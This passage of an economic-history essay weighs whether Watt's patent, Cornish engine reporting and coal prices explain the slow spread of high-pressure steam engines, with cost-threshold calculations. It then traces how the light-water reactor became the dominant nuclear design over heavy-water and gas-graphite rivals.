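Hornblower's case is even weaker evidence that Watt's patent held back rival engines. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, used newly found archive material to show that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license. Haber and Lamoreaux (2021), in *The Battle Over Patents*, report that Hornblower patented his engine in 1781 and sold it to the same customers as Boulton and Watt, who took no legal action against him until 1799, a year before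 their own patent ran out. Boulton and Watt doubted that their patent would stand up in court. In the meantime, many of Hornblower's customers paid them royalties, which made his engine more expensive to use, but he had nearly two decades to improve it.

His real difficulty may have been low steam pressure. According to a history by Trevithick's biographer, reproduced by the reference site Grace's Guide, expansion was as likely to lose as to gain at the boiler pressures Hornblower and Watt used. The worked example above supports this, since the low-pressure engine that cut off its steam early lost more than half its power. A low-pressure engine with two cylinders had the added complication of expansion without much of the benefit.

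*Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (Selgin and Turner, 2011) is the most direct reply to Boldrin and Levine. Selgin and Turner accept that high-pressure steam developed only after 1800 but attribute this to other causes, mainly the common belief that it was too dangerous. They suggest that Watt's patent may even have sped up its development, because Trevithick, to avoid Watt's claims, revived an idea that others thought obsolete. In *Intellectual Steam*, Langlois (2010) describes their legal argument that English law did not let anyone patent a general idea, so Watt could own the condenser but not the use of steam pressure. Langlois, an economist critical of broad patents, found this persuasive.

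This argument is persuasive for the puffer, which had no condenser. It is less persuasive for the engine that saved coal, which needed both high-pressure steam and a condenser. Until 1800 anyone who wanted a condenser had to deal with Boulton and Watt, so an engineer in 1790 could experiment freely with high-pressure steam but not with the two together. The patent may therefore have delayed the first trials of the combination by some years, but it cannot explain the gap between 1800 and the early 1810s, or anything that happened in Lancashire.

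Watt's reputation probably did more than his patent to hold back high-pressure steam. He believed no engine could be better than one that filled its cylinder once per stroke with steam at atmospheric pressure and condensed it in a perfect vacuum. According to *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), he spoke against high pressure at every opportunity. Some writers have suspected a commercial motive, but boilers could burst and scald or kill anyone nearby, and the pumps that Thomas Savery had built with pressurised steam a century earlier were notorious for such accidents. Langlois notes that the metalworking of the day was not yet good enough for high-pressure steam.

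The United States offers a rough check on whether the British patent held back high-pressure engines, because the patent had no force there. If the patent had been the main obstacle, American engineers should have been well ahead. Oliver Evans was building high-pressure engines in Philadelphia in the first years of the 1800s, at about the same time as Trevithick. This is weak evidence, though, since few Americans were building engines of any kind before 1800. Steamboats on the western rivers then widely adopted high-pressure engines and became known for their explosions. This supports Selgin and Turner on the danger, but also shows that many buyers would accept it.

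Watt's engine had added little to the British economy by 1800. Von Tunzelmann calculated that national income that year would have been about 0.1 percent lower if Watt had never invented it. A patent that delayed some further improvement of the engine could therefore hardly have set back industrialisation by the "decade or two" that Boldrin and Levine suggest.

### Cornwall's published engine reports

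Cornwall had rich deposits of copper and tin but no coal, which came by sea from Wales and was expensive. Its deep mines flooded constantly. In 1811 a group of mine owners began paying for a monthly publication on the county's pumping engines and chose Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, to run it. *Lean's Engine Reporter* listed each engine's duty, its technical details and how its operators ran it, so any engineer could see which arrangement worked best and copy it.

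The best engines passed a duty of 40 million in the 1810s and 80 million by the late 1820s. A Cornish bushel held 94 pounds of Welsh coal, so these figures correspond to about 4.7 and 2.3 pounds per horsepower-hour. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* dates the rapid growth to roughly 1811 to 1846, after which the gains tailed off. He argues that the reports gave engineers guidance that theory could not yet provide. An engine's performance depended on its boiler, valves and pump rods together, and it ran day and night under strains that nobody could calculate. By comparing dozens of engines every month, engineers could see which changes were worth making.

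Nuvolari traces the openness to how the mines were owned. Investors, called adventurers, usually divided a mine into 64 shares and often held shares in several mines, so they gained when a neighbouring mine pumped more cheaply. Engineers moved from mine to mine on a separate commission for each engine, so a high position in the reports brought them more work. Neither condition held in Lancashire, where a mill owner had no stake in the fuel bill of the mill next door. When Manchester steam users founded an association on the Cornish model in 1855, it identified members' engines by number rather than by name, and few steam users joined.

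Cornish engineers also took out few patents. Between 1698 and 1812, Cornwall and Woolf, who was then in London, accounted for 12 of the 128 British steam-engine patents, or 9.4 percent. Between 1813 and 1852, Cornwall had 9 of 1,007, or 0.9 percent. Its share fell because patenting elsewhere multiplied, while the Cornish rate rose from about one patent every ten years to about one every four. Still, 9 patents in forty years is very few for the county that led the world in engine design during that time.

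The individual cases are more telling, and they lend some support to Boldrin and Levine, because they show buyers putting off a better engine to avoid royalties, without any lawsuit. Woolf patented his compound engine in 1804 and offered it to the mines from 1812 in return for a share of the fuel savings, the same terms that Boulton and Watt had used. Most owners waited until the patent expired in 1818. In 1823 Woolf invented a valve that made engines much easier to work, and did not patent it. James Sims patented another compound engine in 1841. Other mines avoided it, although it was the second-best engine in the reports.

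Many engineers outside Cornwall did not believe the duties reported there. In 1838 G. H. Palmer told the Institution of Civil Engineers that, on the accepted theory of heat, no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He thought the Cornish figures broke the laws of nature, though he did not accuse the Cornish engineers of lying. Robert Armstrong, who defended Lancashire practice, wrote in 1839 that the reported duties were "gross exaggerations", that the truth was nearer 30 million and that Lancashire had nothing to learn from Cornwall.

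A test in London showed they were wrong. Thomas Wicksteed, an engineer for the East London Waterworks, had studied the engines in Cornwall and urged his company to buy one. The managers hesitated, but in 1838 they bought a second-hand Cornish engine for £7,600 on condition that it kept up a duty of 90 million for twelve months, with a penalty if it did not. Wicksteed then measured it against one of the company's Boulton and Watt engines. The Cornish engine reached 90.8 million, twice Palmer's limit, while the Watt engine reached 40.0 million.

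### The coal price at which high pressure pays

A more efficient engine is not always the cheaper one to own. The high-pressure engine cost more to buy, mainly because of its boiler, so the extra price had to come back as saved coal. Let *KH* and *KL* be the price per horsepower of a high-pressure and a low-pressure engine, *i* the interest rate and *d* the share of the price lost each year to wear. Let *CH* and *CL* be the coal each burns per horsepower-hour, *H* the hours run in a year and *p* the price of coal. A buyer choosing between two new engines finds them equally good when

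*KH* × (*i* + *d*) + *CH* × *H* × *p* = *KL* × (*i* + *d*) + *CL* × *H* × *p*

which rearranges to

*p* = (*KH* − *KL*) × (*i* + *d*) / (*H* × (*CL* − *CH*))

Above this price of coal, high pressure is cheaper. An owner who already has a working Watt engine faces a different sum. The price of that engine is a sunk cost, so *KL* drops out of the formula and the whole price of the new engine has to come back as saved coal:

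*p* = *KH* × (*i* + *d*) / (*H* × (*CL* − *CH*))

Both thresholds can be calculated from Wicksteed's figures. The Cornish engine delivered 135 horsepower, so it cost £56.30 per horsepower. Nuvolari puts a comparable Watt pumping engine at £45 per horsepower and takes interest and wear together as 10 percent a year. The annual cost per horsepower is then £5.63 for the Cornish engine and £4.50 for the Watt engine, a difference of £1.13, or 22.6 shillings. The Cornish engine burned 2.05 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and the Watt engine 4.65. The saving of 2.6 pounds an hour comes to 13,000 pounds, or 5.8 tons, over 5,000 hours. Dividing 22.6 shillings by 5.8 tons gives a threshold of 3.9 shillings a ton for a new engine. Dividing the full £5.63, or 112.6 shillings, gives 19.4 shillings a ton for replacing a working one.

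| Hours run per year | Threshold for a new engine (shillings per ton) | Threshold for replacing a working Watt engine (shillings per ton) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 4.3 | 21.6 |
| 5,000 | 3.9 | 19.4 |
| 5,500 | 3.5 | 17.7 |
| 6,000 | 3.2 | 16.2 |
| 6,500 | 3.0 | 14.9 |
| 8,000 | 2.4 | 12.1 |

(Nuvolari's slides give 3.54 shillings for a new engine at 5,000 hours, but that is the result for 5,500 hours. Two other new-engine entries there are also half a thousand hours out.)

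Because the cost of an existing engine is already sunk, the coal price that justifies replacing it is about five times the price that justifies choosing the Cornish design for a new engine. This ratio holds however many hours the engine runs. If coal cost 10 shillings, a company buying its first pumping engine should have chosen the Cornish design, while a neighboring company with a sound Watt engine should have kept it. A visitor could easily have mistaken the second company's choice for backwardness.

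The £45 for the Watt engine is an estimate, and the Cornish engine was second-hand. If a new Cornish engine had cost a fifth more, the threshold coal price for a first purchase at 5,000 hours would have doubled to 7.8 shillings. The threshold also fell as Cornish engines became more efficient, which made them worth buying in places with cheaper coal. With a duty of 50 million instead of 90.8 million, and the other figures unchanged, it would have been about 11 shillings.

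### London's waterworks

In the late 1830s, a London waterworks paid about 20 shillings a ton for coal, five times the price above which a new Cornish engine was a better choice than a new Watt engine. Even replacing a good Watt engine was worthwhile if the new engine ran for 5,000 hours a year. The East London engine ran almost continuously for its first eighteen months, so 8,000 hours a year is realistic. At that rate it saved about 1,250 tons of coal a year, worth £1,250, against an annual cost of £760 for the whole engine.

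Mill owners' reasons for keeping low-pressure engines do not apply to the waterworks, which used their engines for pumping, as the mines did, and so had no need of smooth rotary motion. Their coal was expensive, and results from Cornwall had been in print for 27 years. Yet the East London engine of 1838 was one of the first high-pressure expansive pumping engines built outside Cornwall.

The formula leaves out only one serious drawback, the danger of explosion. At 5,000 hours, a new Cornish engine of this size would have saved £783 in coal for £152 in extra capital cost, a net gain of £631 a year. To cancel that gain, an explosion would have had to destroy the entire £7,600 engine every twelve years. According to figures from 1870 charted by Nuvolari, Cornwall had fewer than 40 boiler explosions in every decade from the 1810s to the 1860s. Lean's reports of the 1830s covered about sixty pumping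 engines, and the county had others. Even if every explosion had wrecked one of those sixty, each engine would have lasted at least fifteen years on average. The true risk must have been well below that, and most explosions would have cost far less than a whole engine. This calculation leaves out the people killed, who also numbered fewer than 40 in each decade.

The delay in London looks like a real case of an industry stuck on an early design, and doubt about the Cornish figures seems to have caused it. The waterworks had access to the figures but had reasonable grounds to doubt them, because leading engineers said the theory of heat ruled them out. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, the error was remediable if somebody could have removed the doubt for less than the gain. Wicksteed's company did this with a visit to Cornwall and a penalty clause, which cost little compared with a saving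 of several hundred pounds a year. Another waterworks could have made the same bargain years earlier, when the best duties had already passed 80 million, but nothing in the record suggests that one tried.

### Lancashire's mills

Contemporaries who favoured high pressure blamed prejudice for Lancashire's delay. John Farey, who wrote the standard treatise on the steam engine, complained of apathy about fuel in the northern manufacturing districts. William Fairbairn, a leading Manchester engineer, recalled in 1849 that he had to introduce the change "cautiously, almost insidiously". James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, wrote in 1852 that timid traditions had weighed on the district for nearly forty years. These witnesses were well informed, but they had argued for the winning side and were describing their opponents after the fact.

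A more flattering explanation for the mill owners' refusal is that their coal was cheap. Lancashire mills stood close to coalfields, and von Tunzelmann estimated that in 1835 a new high-pressure mill engine would have paid only where coal cost more than 12 shillings a ton. By that estimate, many mill owners were right to refuse. The French experience fits this explanation. Coal there cost at least 28 shillings a ton and on average about 36 in the manufacturing districts. Humphrey Edwards, Woolf's former partner, took the compound engine to France in the 1810s, and about 300 were at work there by 1824. It soon became the standard French factory engine, while British mill owners, who had cheaper coal, ignored it.

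Later evidence on prices undermines the 12-shilling figure. In the 1841 price list of Benjamin Hick, who built both types, a 40-horsepower low-pressure engine cost £960 and its boiler £240, while a compound engine of the same power cost £1,130 and its boiler £320. With 5 percent interest, and wear of 7.5 percent a year on the engine and 12.5 percent on the boiler, the annual capital cost was £4.05 per horsepower for the low-pressure engine and £4.93 for the compound. The compound burned 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and the low-pressure engine burned 14, so over 3,800 working hours a year the compound saved 15.3 tons per horsepower. A new compound engine was therefore cheaper overall wherever coal cost more than 1.15 shillings a ton, and even waste coal at a pithead cost more than that.

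The two estimates differ mainly because of the boiler. Von Tunzelmann assumed that its price rose in proportion to its heating surface, which put the boilers for a 30-horsepower engine at £1,500, while Hick charged £260. Replacing Hick's boiler price with £1,500 raises the threshold for an engine of that size from about 1.2 shillings to 10.6, close to von Tunzelmann's answer. Hick's prices deserve more weight because they are for engines that a mill could order. With coal at 6 shillings, a mill choosing a new 40-horsepower engine in 1841 would have saved about £150 a year by buying the compound.

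Sunk cost justifies only part of the delay. Replacing a working 40-horsepower Watt engine was worthwhile only if coal cost more than 6.5 shillings a ton, so a mill with cheaper coal did well to keep its engine until it wore out. At 7.5 percent wear a year, that would take about thirteen years. An owner who bought a Watt engine in 1835 could reasonably have run it until the late 1840s, when Nasmyth dated the change. But the price list does not justify buying a new low-pressure engine in 1841. Nasmyth also reported that after 1848 owners were getting far more work out of the same engines, which suggests that they could have improved the old ones for much less than the price of a replacement.

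Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, reassessed why Cornwall adopted high-pressure steam so early and Lancashire so late. Nuvolari concludes from this work that engineers in each trade had their own habits and rules of thumb for improving engines. Cornish engineers worked on saving fuel, while builders of mill engines worked on reliability and even motion, because a jerky engine was no use for driving machinery. An engine that expands its steam pushes hard at the start of each stroke and weakly at the end, so the Cornish pumping engine could not be put in a mill unchanged. Woolf's two cylinders evened out the push but needed somewhat more fuel, as their use in French factories from the 1820s showed.

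Nuvolari, following Paul David, links this account to the one based on coal prices through the local learning that Cimoli and Dosi described. In the 1810s the high-pressure engine was worth its price only where coal was expensive, so only engineers in those places used it and learned to improve it. The low-pressure engine meanwhile barely gained in fuel efficiency. By the late 1830s Cornish learning had made high pressure worthwhile almost everywhere, but mill engineers had spent a generation on other problems and had little experience of their own to counter Palmer's and Armstrong's doubts. Low pressure had made sense for the mills in 1815, but by 1841 keeping it out of habit was costing them money. An industry can fall behind in this way without network effects or patents if what engineers learn elsewhere doesn't reach it.

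The unjustified part of the delay may have lasted only ten or fifteen years. Compound engines had probably become the better buy for new mills some years before Hick's price list, and Lancashire was changing over by the end of the 1840s. The national cost is harder to judge. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) cites estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that replacing steam with water and wind would have cost 0.3 percent of national income in 1830–50 and 1.2 percent in 1850–70, with much of the increase due to higher working pressures. Bottomley thinks these figures are too low. His count of engines in Suffolk found many that official returns had missed, including some that did work neither water nor wind could have done.

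## Case history: how the light-water reactor became the standard

Christopher Hinton, who was in charge of building Britain's reactors, told a United Nations conference in the 1950s that one of Trevithick's high-pressure boilers had blown up, killed eight men and set back the steam engine by many years. He wanted nuclear engineers to avoid a similar accident. Robin Cowan, the economist whose model has buyers learn a design's worth by trying it, quotes this warning in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), a history of how the industry settled on its main design.

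Cowan argues that the light-water reactor took over the market even though many experts thought other designs were better. The US Navy adopted it early for submarines and spent heavily on improving it. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water had too long a lead for them to catch up.

### What the moderator and the coolant do

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms of uranium-235, which make up only 0.72 percent of natural uranium. An atom that absorbs a neutron splits and releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. These neutrons travel too fast for uranium-235 to absorb them easily, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons as they bounce off its atoms. A good moderator absorbs few neutrons. A fluid called the coolant carries heat out of the core to make steam for a turbine.

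Ordinary water, which engineers call light water, both slows the neutrons and cools the core. It slows neutrons quickly, so the core can be small, but it absorbs so many that natural uranium cannot keep the chain reaction going. The fuel has to be enriched to about 3 percent uranium-235. In the pressurised-water version, developed by Westinghouse, the water in the core stays liquid and boils water in a second circuit. In General Electric's boiling-water version, steam from the core goes straight to the turbine.

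In heavy water, each hydrogen atom already carries an extra neutron and seldom absorbs another. A heavy-water reactor can therefore run on natural uranium, but heavy water makes up only about one part in 5,000 of natural water and is expensive to separate. Graphite is cheaper but absorbs more neutrons. The British and French gas-graphite reactors could run on natural uranium only because their designers limited other neutron losses by using light metal casings for the fuel and a very large core. Carbon dioxide gas carried off the heat. Britain later developed the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), which used enriched fuel to run hotter. *Rapport d'information*, by the French senators Coudé du Foresto, Armengaud and colleagues (1970), gives gas temperatures of 650°C for the AGR and 410°C for the older type.

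| Reactor | Moderator | Coolant | Uranium-235 in the fuel | Share of heat turned into electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | About 3% | About 33% |
| Heavy-water (Canadian type) | Heavy water | Heavy water | 0.72% (natural) | About 30% |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | 0.72% (natural) | About 30% |
| AGR | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | About 2.5% | About 40% |

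A heavy-water reactor also gets more heat from natural uranium than a gas-graphite reactor does. The senators put the figures at nearly 10,000 megawatt-days per tonne of fuel, against 4,000 to 5,000.

The designs also fail in different ways. Fuel gives off heat from radioactive decay even after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor that loses its coolant can melt. If a pipe breaks in a light-water reactor, the hot pressurised water flashes into steam. The chain reaction stops because the water was also the moderator, but the small core can overheat within minutes unless emergency pumps refill it. Operators of a gas-graphite reactor have more time, because the large mass of graphite absorbs heat and the gas cannot boil away. But uranium metal fuel can catch fire, as it did in 1957 at Windscale, a British reactor that made plutonium for weapons. In the Canadian heavy-water reactor, a tank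 of cool moderator surrounds the fuel tubes and can absorb heat in an emergency. But if the coolant in the tubes boils, the chain reaction speeds up, so the reactor needs fast shutdown systems.

### From submarines to power stations

In 1955, according to Cowan, engineers thought that about 100 types of reactor were feasible, because fuels, moderators and coolants can combine in many ways. By 1958 they were seriously considering about 12. Cost estimates did little to help them choose. Studies that Theodore Stern summarised in 1954 estimated the cost of electricity at 6.4 mills (0.64 cents) per kilowatt-hour from a boiling-water reactor, 6.5 from a fast breeder (which has no moderator and makes more fuel than it uses), 6.8 from a pressurised-water reactor and 10.3 from a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty.

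The Navy had already chosen light water. Hyman Rickover, who ran its nuclear propulsion programme, had ordered studies of several coolants and made the choice before the other studies were complete. Light water allowed a small core, which suited a submarine, and the Navy cared much less than a power company about the price of fuel. In terms of Arthur's model, the Navy was a buyer with unusual preferences that arrived first and then bought repeatedly. *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, went to sea in 1955. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Its main contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, had by then finished or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

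Political urgency led the United States to use the Navy's reactor design in power stations. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American officials wanted a civilian plant running soon, before other countries could turn to the Soviet Union for nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. Rickover's team had been working on a reactor for an aircraft carrier, and he proposed a civilian plant as a fallback so that the work could continue and help a later carrier if the Navy shelved this one. Westinghouse completed the resulting plant, a 60-megawatt pressurised-water reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in late 1957.

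Despite the American hurry, the Soviet Union and Britain both opened nuclear power plants before the United States did. deLeon (1979), in *Advanced Technology and Public Policy*, compares reactor programmes in six countries and notes that the Soviet Union opened a 5-megawatt plant at Obninsk in 1954. Britain opened Calder Hall, a much larger gas-graphite station, in 1956.

Light-water reactors reached continental Europe with American help. France hoped that Euratom, the atomic energy community that six European countries founded in the late 1950s, would spread the French gas-graphite design. Instead Euratom made an agreement with the United States, which offered subsidies and cheap enriched uranium. Cowan notes that the subsidies covered only reactor types tested in the United States, which favoured Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries. In 1961 West German utilities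 chose an American boiling-water reactor over a British gas-graphite one for their first commercial-sized plant. The fuel came from the United States through Euratom.

### Fixed prices and the wave of orders

American utilities were slow to buy reactors because coal was cheap and the early plants had gone over budget. To encourage them, Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents in 1957, a measure that Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* counts as a subsidy to the industry. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes further federal incentives in 1962.

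The breakthrough came in 1963, when General Electric sold a 515-megawatt boiling-water plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey. The company promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent less than the Atomic Energy Commission had estimated the year before. Oyster Creek was a "turnkey" plant, meaning the manufacturer fixed the price in advance, paid for any overrun and handed over a station ready to run. Westinghouse soon offered the same terms. According to deLeon, utilities ordered 6 light-water reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 30 in 1967.

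Both manufacturers had badly underestimated their costs. deLeon cites an estimate that they lost more than $750 million on 12 turnkey plants, or over $60 million each, though the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) counts 14 such plants. Many utilities took the turnkey prices as a guide to what reactors cost and then ordered more without the guarantee. Utilities had ordered most of the plants now in existence before real figures were available for building and running the first commercial ones. Cowan notes that in 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average new order was for 926.

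Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the owner of a better design can win over its first buyers with subsidies. The turnkey contracts resemble such subsidies, but the two manufacturers that offered them misjudged their own costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. A manufacturer that is overconfident about its costs and has enough money can win buyers from a rival with a better reactor. The Canadian and British rivals were also less able to compete for buyers because their designs belonged to state agencies with small home markets.

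### The countries that started with other designs

Canada stayed with its own heavy-water reactor design, CANDU. The Allies had assigned heavy-water research to Canadian scientists during the war. Afterwards the United States refused to share enriched uranium, but Canada had plenty of natural uranium. Canadian engineers put the fuel in many separate pressurised tubes instead of one large pressure vessel, and a CANDU reactor first fed power to the Ontario grid in 1962. Two years later the provincial utility, Ontario Hydro, ordered two 500-megawatt units, which began the Pickering station. The head of Canada's nuclear agency calculated that the country generated 85 percent more nuclear electricity per person than the United States in December 1973. Light water's lead therefore did not shut out a rival design that had a committed home government and repeat orders from its main customer.

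Britain began with gas-graphite reactors because its bomb programme needed plutonium and it, too, lacked enriched uranium. It won export orders from Japan and Italy in 1959, but the reactors soon looked expensive next to coal. In the mid-1960s the government chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) over the American boiling-water reactor, which brought accusations of "nuclear nationalism". Development problems delayed the new stations for years. In 1973 the state electricity company asked for American pressurised-water reactors, but the government picked a British design that used heavy water as its moderator and ordinary water as its coolant. That design also ran into trouble, and the government dropped it in 1978. It then opened the way for a pressurised-water plant, while also ordering two more AGR stations.

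France had not chosen its gas-graphite reactor for its merits as a source of electricity either. *Political Designs* (Hecht 2019), a history of the early French programme, traces the choice to a committee of the atomic energy commission (CEA). In 1951, when no country was selling enriched uranium, the committee set a target of 15 kilograms of plutonium within five years. It chose graphite over heavy water officially because French industry already made graphite. An engineer who worked on the early designs suggested another motive. Many of the people with experience of heavy water were Communists, and choosing graphite made it easier to exclude them.

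Reactors are run differently to make plutonium than to generate electricity. To get plutonium pure enough for weapons, operators of the G2 reactor at Marcoule had to remove each piece of fuel within 250 days, long before it had released most of its energy. The state electricity company, EDF, therefore changed nearly everything in the CEA's first proposal for a power station. By 1967 EDF was lobbying to drop gas-graphite reactors. De Gaulle's government refused, but on 13 November 1969 the government of his successor, Georges Pompidou, announced that EDF would build several large plants using enriched uranium.

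The senators investigated this decision in 1970 and largely endorsed it. They reported that light-water plants cost 10 to 20 percent less to build, while gas-graphite plants cost about 10 percent more to run and had probably stopped being profitable around 1964. They also thought gas-graphite reactors were too complicated, since one like Saint-Laurent's had 3,000 fuel channels to load and monitor. They warned that such estimates were fragile. Raising the discount rate, which sets how heavily the cost of capital counts, from 7 to 10 percent made electricity from either design over 20 percent more expensive.

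Both gas-graphite and light-water reactors had operating problems in France. The third reactor at Chinon, a gas-graphite design, was unavailable for 76 percent of its first two years, and its operators had to replace all 37,000 fuel elements. In October 1969 a loading error at Saint-Laurent melted 50 kilograms of uranium. Hecht told the Luxembourg magazine forum (2015) that the press and official speeches linked this accident to the end of gas-graphite, although EDF had already decided to abandon the design. France's only light-water power station, which it shared with Belgium at Chooz, was out of action from February 1968 to May 1970, including the day the government chose light water.

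The senators' report is good evidence that light water was the better purchase in 1970, but it does not contradict Cowan. They attributed its success to the huge sums American companies had spent on solving its problems, and to a home market large enough to justify the expense. They also thought light water had already won worldwide when the ministers decided. Arthur's model predicts that a design can become better because others have bought it. Some of the apparent advantage may also have come from the turnkey contracts, since EDF had based its case partly on the recent fall in American reactor costs. In Hecht's book on the subject, *The Radiance of France*, commercial demands prevail over national pride, according to a review in Not Even Past. The oil crisis of 1973 then settled the matter. Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* reports that EDF ordered 16 pressurised-water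 reactors in 1974, which doubled its order book.

deLeon explains these outcomes by who controlled each programme. In the United States and Canada, the government agency, the manufacturer and the utility shared the work and the expense, and control passed from one to the next as the reactor approached the market. In Britain and France the research agency held on too long. Allen (1976), in *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development*, adds that national prestige distorts the choice of technology, and recommends against putting all the effort into one project, as Britain did.

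This account partly conflicts with Cowan's emphasis on an early lead. Britain had the first large power station and the first exports, yet fell far behind West Germany, which started about ten years later. However, West Germany succeeded by licensing the design that already had the most experience, so the American lead still affected it.

The Soviet Union provides a rough check on whether light water had real advantages, because American subsidies and sales prices did not reach it. Its engineers worked on at least six reactor types, demonstrated four and settled on two. One was the pressurised-water reactor, and the other, which was cooled by ordinary water and moderated by graphite, resembled the reactors that had made Soviet plutonium. deLeon calls the evidence for their reasons sketchy but mentions the pressurised-water type's lower construction costs and better operating efficiency. This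 suggests that light water did have real advantages, although the Soviet Navy was also using it in submarines, which may have influenced the choice.

### What experience was worth

Cowan's explanation works only if reactors improve as companies build and run more of them. The clearest example comes from Pickering, which used a rival design. Its first unit took 91 days to get from first criticality, when the chain reaction first sustains itself, to full power. The second took 53 days, the third 18 and the fourth 12. Cowan also cites the economist Martin Zimmerman, who estimated that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent and completing the second cut it by a further 4 percent. Joskow and Rozanski (1977), in *The effects of learning by doing on nuclear plant operating reliability*, found that plants became more reliable as their operators gained experience.

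These figures show increasing returns, but the returns seem to level off quickly. If two plants bring a saving of about 16 percent and later ones add little, a neglected design could catch up on construction costs after a few orders. In Arthur's model, several designs could then survive. But a utility that builds one of the first plants bears the extra cost, while later buyers get much of the benefit. Zimmerman's estimate also leaves out the research and testing that the Navy had paid for before any utility placed an order.

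Experience with one plant also helps less at a different one. In *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing*, Lester and McCabe (1993) found that American light-water reactors performed worse than French ones partly because the United States had several varieties and few sites with more than one unit. Pickering's four units stood side by side, so its rapid improvement was probably close to the most that learning can achieve. The Navy's head start would have helped most with problems its reactors shared with power stations, such as making reliable fuel.

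### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan's main statistical evidence is the load factor, a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce running constantly at full power. Up to 1987, light-water and gas-graphite reactors both averaged 63 percent, and heavy-water reactors averaged 73 percent. These averages give no reason to prefer gas-graphite to light-water reactors. The difference for heavy water is large, because a plant running at 73 percent generates about 16 percent more electricity than one of the same size running at 63 percent.

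Some of this gap comes from the design. Operators can refuel a CANDU reactor tube by tube while it runs, whereas they must shut down a light-water reactor to refuel it, and five weeks of shutdown a year would lower a reactor's average by nearly ten points. But gas-graphite reactors can also refuel while running, and they did no better than light water. Management and regulation must therefore matter too, and Cowan notes that the averages do not control for differences in regulation. If each country counts once, instead of each reactor, light water looks much better, mainly because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, though heavy water still comes out ahead. Most of the large heavy-water reactors belonged to a single utility, Ontario Hydro, so the figures cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of the operator.

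The cost evidence has the same weakness. Hugh McIntyre estimated in *Scientific American* in 1975 that Pickering's electricity cost about 75 percent as much as electricity from a comparable American plant. Nuclear plants have high fixed costs and cheap fuel. If all the costs were fixed, running at 73 instead of 63 percent of capacity would make each kilowatt-hour 14 percent cheaper, which is more than half of the 25 percent difference McIntyre estimated. Ontario Hydro later published two estimates of its generating costs, a higher one that assumed the world's average load factor and a lower one that assumed its own management would do better. As a publicly owned utility, it could also borrow more cheaply than a private American one, which matters a great deal for a reactor that needs a large stock of expensive heavy water before it starts.

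The AGR shows how much the judgment of a reactor design depends on when the judgment is made. For most of the 1970s the AGR was notorious for delays, and Britain's electricity company wanted to replace it with an American design. Cowan reports that it had been more reliable than the other types since the mid-1980s. This recovery suggests that a troubled design can improve with enough time and money, but it does not show that the AGR was worth what Britain spent on it.

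Cowan accepts that nobody can prove light water inferior. He defines the superior design as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefits if it had become the standard, so a proof would require the history of an industry that never existed. Some later writers leave out this caution. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog post that refers readers to Cowan's article, states as fact that light water blocked safer and cheaper designs. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety*, which also cites Cowan, attributes light water's success to American politics, industrial interests and accumulated know-how, and says that dependence on it kept engineers from developing a safer reactor. Hervé Bercegol, in *The technological priorities of French nuclear power*, says that writers have since questioned light water's economic advantage in 1969, but he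 cites only Cowan for this. These works therefore add little independent evidence that the alternatives were better.

### What the buyers could have known

If light water was the worse design, choosing it was probably a second-degree case in Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme, a mistake that nobody could have recognised at the time. In 1954 nobody could tell from the best cost estimates which of the leading designs was cheapest. To find out which was better, somebody would have had to build several of them at full size and compare the results over many years. Allen notes that the American government's early programme developed many types in parallel rather than relying on one.

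The American orders of 1966 and 1967 are harder to justify. Utilities ordered fifty reactors in those two years, although nobody had run one of that size and waiting would have cost them little while coal was cheap. However, a few years' delay would mainly have shown them how much light-water plants actually cost. They might then have bought more coal plants and learned nothing about heavy-water or graphite reactors.

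Many of the people who chose light water also thought it would be temporary. The French senators expected it to fill the gap until high-temperature reactors and fast breeders were ready. They reported that breeders were generally expected to enter commercial service in about fifteen years, though American nuclear specialists told them it would take 25 or 30. On either forecast, there was little reason to spend heavily on another temporary design. Breeders did not displace light water, and by the 1980s its long record had become a reason to keep it. In a survey about future plants, American utility executives rejected every radical departure from proven technology and asked for light-water reactors with simpler safety systems, according to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*.

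## Later performance of the light-water reactor and its rivals

The first large fast breeder, the 1,240-megawatt Superphénix in south-eastern France, started up in 1985, about when the French senators had expected. It closed for good in 1998, having generated less than 7 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and nobody ordered a second.

Governments have built at least a few reactors of every main type that light-water reactors displaced. The performance of those reactors is a partial test of the claim that the industry passed over a better design.

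### Sodium-cooled fast reactors

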